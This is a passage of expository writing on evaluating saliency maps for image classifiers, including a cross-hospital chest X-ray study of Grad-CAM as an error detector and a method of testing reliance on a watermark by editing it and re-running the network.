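A doctor may also use a map to decide whether to believe a single diagnosis. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues ran a large user study of feature attribution on image tasks. Adebayo and colleagues report that the maps in that study were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

The results of such studies depend heavily on what participants are asked. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate gradient maps on statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A false map could get a high rating on this statement if it neatly outlines the object. *LLEXICORP* (2025), which explains in words the concepts a CNN has detected, asked participants whether the highlighted areas were right. They agreed only 61% of the time, but their answers also depend on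 where they expected the concept to be.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants heatmaps of images with at least two objects and asked which class the model was focusing on, a question with a correct answer. Eigen-CAM would fail this task by design. If each image had two possible classes and participants saw the map for each, the two maps would be identical and participants would be right half the time on average.

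The largest recent test, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), did not use human readers. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 and a transformer on X-rays from the NIH in the United States, then tested both models on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. They calculated how strongly each map's highlighting was concentrated on the chest (the lift measure with the chest as the target), which a reader might also look for. They used Grad-CAM for every decision, and LIME and SHAP on smaller samples.

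They then checked whether this concentration separated correct findings from false ones. The table gives the probability that a correct finding scores higher than a false one, for the DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM. A useless score would get 0.5. The model's confidence is its distance from the decision threshold:

| Test site | Map concentrated on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
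| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were informative only in Hanoi, and even there the model's confidence was a better guide. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector set up at the NIH did not improve it by more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, it made the detector for the DenseNet-121 worse. At the NIH, findings whose maps concentrated on the chest had been wrong slightly more often than other findings with similar confidence, so the detector had learned to treat such maps as a sign of error.

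Chapagai and colleagues argue that a confident false finding comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding. A map can therefore be faithful and look medically sensible while the diagnosis is wrong. However, they measure only how concentrated the map is on the whole chest, which would miss errors a radiologist might notice, such as a highlighted shadow that is actually a rib. They also cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

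### Changing the watermark and running the network again

The doctor has a more direct option, which is to edit the watermark and see what the network does. Lapuschkin and colleagues' experiments with the horse tag worked this way. Adebayo and colleagues turn the idea into a number, which they call the spurious score. They take images that lack the tag and that the network doesn't assign to the tag's class $j$, add the tag, and count how often the answer changes to $j$:

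$$\text{score} = P\big(\text{prediction with tag} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without tag} \neq j\big)$$

They treated a network as reliant on the tag if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every planted signal and every class. The doctor could also erase the watermark from X-rays that have it. Recording the logit as well as the diagnosis is useful because a watermark can raise the pneumonia score substantially without changing the diagnosis on an X-ray that was already clear-cut.

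Direct testing answers her question without requiring a theory of how to divide credit among pixels, but it can take many more runs of the network than a saliency map does. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that directly testing a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 queries. A simpler test with one fixed edit needs only two runs per X-ray, but it doesn't show how the network responds to other versions of the watermark.

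The number of X-rays tested also matters. If the watermark changes the diagnosis in 1% of cases, a test on 100 randomly chosen X-rays has a 37% chance of showing no change ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). With 300 X-rays, the chance falls to about 5%.

As with deletion tests, the edit itself can affect the network. If the doctor covers the watermark with a black rectangle, she can put the same rectangle over an empty part of other copies for comparison. Painting a realistic background over the watermark is better still.

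Erasing the watermark can also have no effect because the network can use another feature instead, such as the scanner's grain. The user then has to remove both to see an effect. Ten suspected features give 1,024 combinations to try, and she can only test the features she has thought of.
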